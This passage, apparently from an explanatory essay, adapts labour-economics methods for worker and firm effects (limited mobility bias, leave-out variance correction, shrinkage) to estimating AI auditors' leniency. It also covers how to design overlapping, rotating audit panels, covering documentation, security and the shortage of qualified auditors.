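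Economists encountered the problem when they asked whether high-wage workers tend to work at high-wage firms. Several studies found the opposite, with correlations of −0.28 in France and between −0.47 and −0.55 in Norway. Andrews, Gill and colleagues (2006), in *High wage workers and low wage firms*, derived formulas for how much estimation error contributes to such results. They showed that estimates of a positive correlation are too low on average when the model has no other explanatory variables, or only ones unrelated to the worker and firm effects. The 2008 journal version calls this "limited mobility bias" because it is larger when fewer workers change firms.

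In Andrews and colleagues' German data, the correction moved the correlation only from −0.19 to −0.15. When they also changed which plants and workers they included, the corrected correlation was 0.23. *High wage workers match with high wage firms* (Andrews, Gill and colleagues, 2012) later found a clearly positive correlation in German social security records.

A large panel can still have thin overlap. Jochmans and Weidner examined a network of 11,945 primary-school teachers in North Carolina, linked by shared pupils. A common shortcut calculates the variance of a teacher's estimated effect as if the other teachers' effects were known. The true variance here was about 2.5 times as large as the shortcut implied. In a British network of 365 occupations, which had many more links per occupation on average than the teachers had, the shortcut understated the variance by only about 3% on average.

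The teachers were hard to compare partly because few of them changed schools, and Jochmans and Weidner warn that collecting more years of data wouldn't automatically help. AI auditors could have the same problem if those in the same country often evaluate the same systems but those in different countries rarely do. More domestic audits would then do little to help compare auditors across countries.

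### Correcting the variances

Analysts correct the estimated variance of leniency by subtracting the part that comes from noise. Older corrections assume that every result is equally noisy, so they can fail when some audits use 50 cases and others use 500, especially if the small audits are the ones that link groups of auditors.

Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten (2018), in *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, avoid this assumption by estimating the noise in each result separately. For audits, the steps would be:

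1. Remove one result and fit the model to the others.
2. Use the fitted model to predict the missing result.
3. Multiply the actual result by the prediction error.
4. Repeat for every result, then use these products to calculate how much noise has added to the variance of leniency, and subtract that amount.

On average, the product in step 3 equals the variance of the noise in the removed result. Noise in the other results affects the prediction, but it is unrelated to the noise in the removed result, so its effect on the product averages out to zero. If several results from the same auditor and system share noise, the analyst should remove them at the same time.

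In Italian pay records, the correction substantially reduced the wage inequality attributed to firms and greatly increased the estimated tendency of high-wage workers to work at high-wage firms. Kline and colleagues also estimated firms' pay premiums separately for older and younger workers. The two sets had a correlation of nearly 0.9 after the correction. The uncorrected correlation was 0.54, which might suggest that firms treated the age groups very differently. Similarly, auditors' leniency on privacy and on security could look weakly related just because both estimates are noisy.

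The method requires a panel that stays connected when the analyst removes any one result. It can't work with the chain or the hub, because the model has no way to predict any audit's result once that audit is removed. The twelve-audit design stays connected, but a variance estimated from only four auditors would still be very uncertain and could be negative. Even in large panels, the usual confidence intervals can be wrong when only a few workers link two blocks of firms, and Kline and colleagues propose a different kind for this case.

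### Shrinking individual estimates

The leave-out correction gives a better estimate of how much auditors differ, but it doesn't make any particular auditor's leniency more precise. Shrinkage does this by pulling each estimate towards the average. If *V* is the true variance of leniency and *E* is the error variance of an auditor's estimate, the analyst multiplies the estimate's distance from the average by:

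*V*/(*V* + *E*)

If both variances are 9, the factor is 0.5, so an auditor who appears 8 points more lenient than average counts as 4 points more lenient. With more overlap, *E* might fall to 3, which would raise the factor to 0.75. The same auditor would then count as 6 points more lenient.

Shrinkage reduces the average error across all auditors but increases the expected error for unusually lenient or strict ones. When true leniency and the error in estimating it both have a variance of 9, shrinkage halves the average squared error, from 9 to 4.5. But if an auditor's true leniency is 8 points above average, the shrunken estimate will be about 4 on average, and its expected squared error will be about 18, twice the error without shrinkage. Scores for systems that only this auditor assesses would stay about 4 points too high on average. If leniency is normally distributed, shrinkage increases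 the expected error for about one auditor in twelve, those more than 5.2 points from the average.

A very lenient new auditor who has little overlap with other auditors gets only a small correction, so a developer looking for a generous result might prefer one. Publishing each auditor's unshrunken leniency estimate and its standard error would help readers spot such cases.

Shrinkage is most useful for describing a large group of auditors. Ridge regression, one form of shrinkage, penalises large effects. In the simulations of *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026), it recovered the overall distribution of effects much better than ordinary least squares, but estimates of individual effects remained imprecise. In pay data, ridge regression also changed the estimated covariance between worker and firm effects from negative to positive.

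A shrinkage method will also produce comparisons between unconnected groups of auditors, which ordinary least squares can't do. Those comparisons depend entirely on the assumption that the groups have the same average, so analysts should check that a panel is connected before applying shrinkage. If a panel includes different kinds of auditors, such as people and judge models, it makes sense to shrink each kind towards its own average.

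### A layout for an audit programme

Zhang and Esposito suggest a simple design for a company that rates its own agent. In every batch, two reviewers score some of the same items. At least one reviewer works on all the batches, and analysts estimate the reviewers' severity within batches before they report a trend.

A programme with four auditors and six systems could use the twelve-audit design in each round. Organisers would first list the auditors who are qualified to assess each system and have no stake in it. They would then randomly assign auditors to the design's rows and systems to its columns, repeating the draw if the result breaks a restriction. The auditors would finish scoring before seeing each other's results.

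Rotation limits an auditor's dependence on a developer, but a programme that replaces everyone at once can't compare the new round with the old one. Suppose four auditors assess one system's old version in one round, and four assess its new version in the next. With *v* again as the noise variance of one audit, the variance of the estimated change depends on how many auditors stay:

| Auditors who stay | Variance of the estimated change | Standard error if each audit has 3 points of noise |
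|---|---|---|
| 4 | *v*/2 | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 2*v*/3 | 2.4 points |
| 1 | 2*v* | 4.2 points |
| 0 | No estimate | No estimate |

Replacing one auditor in each round therefore reduces precision only slightly. But after four rounds, none of the original auditors remain, so a comparison with the first round has to go through the versions in between, which adds noise. An auditor who stays throughout provides a direct comparison between any two rounds, as reviewer A did for Zara. Organisers need anchors to check that this auditor's standard hasn't changed, and a second long-serving auditor in case the first leaves.

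Each result also needs a record of the system version, the auditor's prompts and tools, the judge model's version, the scoring criteria and the level of access. If an auditor changes any of these in a way that could affect scores, analysts can treat it as a new auditor and repeat some old work under both set-ups. Brundage and colleagues recommend enough documentation for another auditor to reproduce the audit. They also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, such as when the developer changes the model or its safety settings.

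Published results should name the auditor, but Brundage and colleagues report that this doesn't always happen. A permanent code such as "auditor 17" would be enough to estimate leniency, but readers need the name to check for conflicts of interest. Subcontractors matter too, because if two audit firms hire the same specialist to test for biological risks, their agreement on that part isn't independent evidence.

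### Cost, security and the small pool of auditors

Assessing six systems once each takes six audits. The minimum connected panel takes nine, the intermediate design takes twelve, and the full design takes 24. The extra audits cost money and take skilled people away from systems that nobody has audited. A programme that only needs to find serious faults might do better to spend the money on longer audits or on systems it hasn't audited.

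The amount of overlap can vary with the type of test. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring for things that change quickly, reviews after events such as a new release, and deep assessments once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as governance. Several auditors could run the automated tests on every system at little extra cost. For the deep assessments, organisers could have a second auditor repeat a random sample with the same access, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as a way to check audit quality. Re-marking the first auditor's records would be cheaper but would test only judgment.

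Security can conflict with overlap. Brundage and colleagues mention dividing an audit so that different auditors examine different parts of a company. This limits how much any one auditor could leak, but if no two auditors judge the same part, their standards can't be compared. They also note that companies may worry about information spreading between competitors who share an auditor, but a panel needs auditors who work for several companies. One solution is for two auditors to examine the same material on the company's premises, or in a secure computing environment that lets them run tests but not take anything away. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested such an environment, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

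The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies that make it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. They propose barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, requiring other team members to disclose theirs, and training academic researchers to enlarge the pool.

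A larger pool would reduce a programme's dependence on any one auditor and could bring in people with different blind spots. But each new auditor needs at least one extra audit to join the panel, so ten auditors and six systems need a minimum of 15 audits. If the number of audits doesn't grow with the pool, auditors share fewer systems with each other, and each auditor's leniency becomes harder to estimate. A programme that can run only 12 audits a round would therefore do better to use four auditors at a time and bring in the others gradually through rotation.
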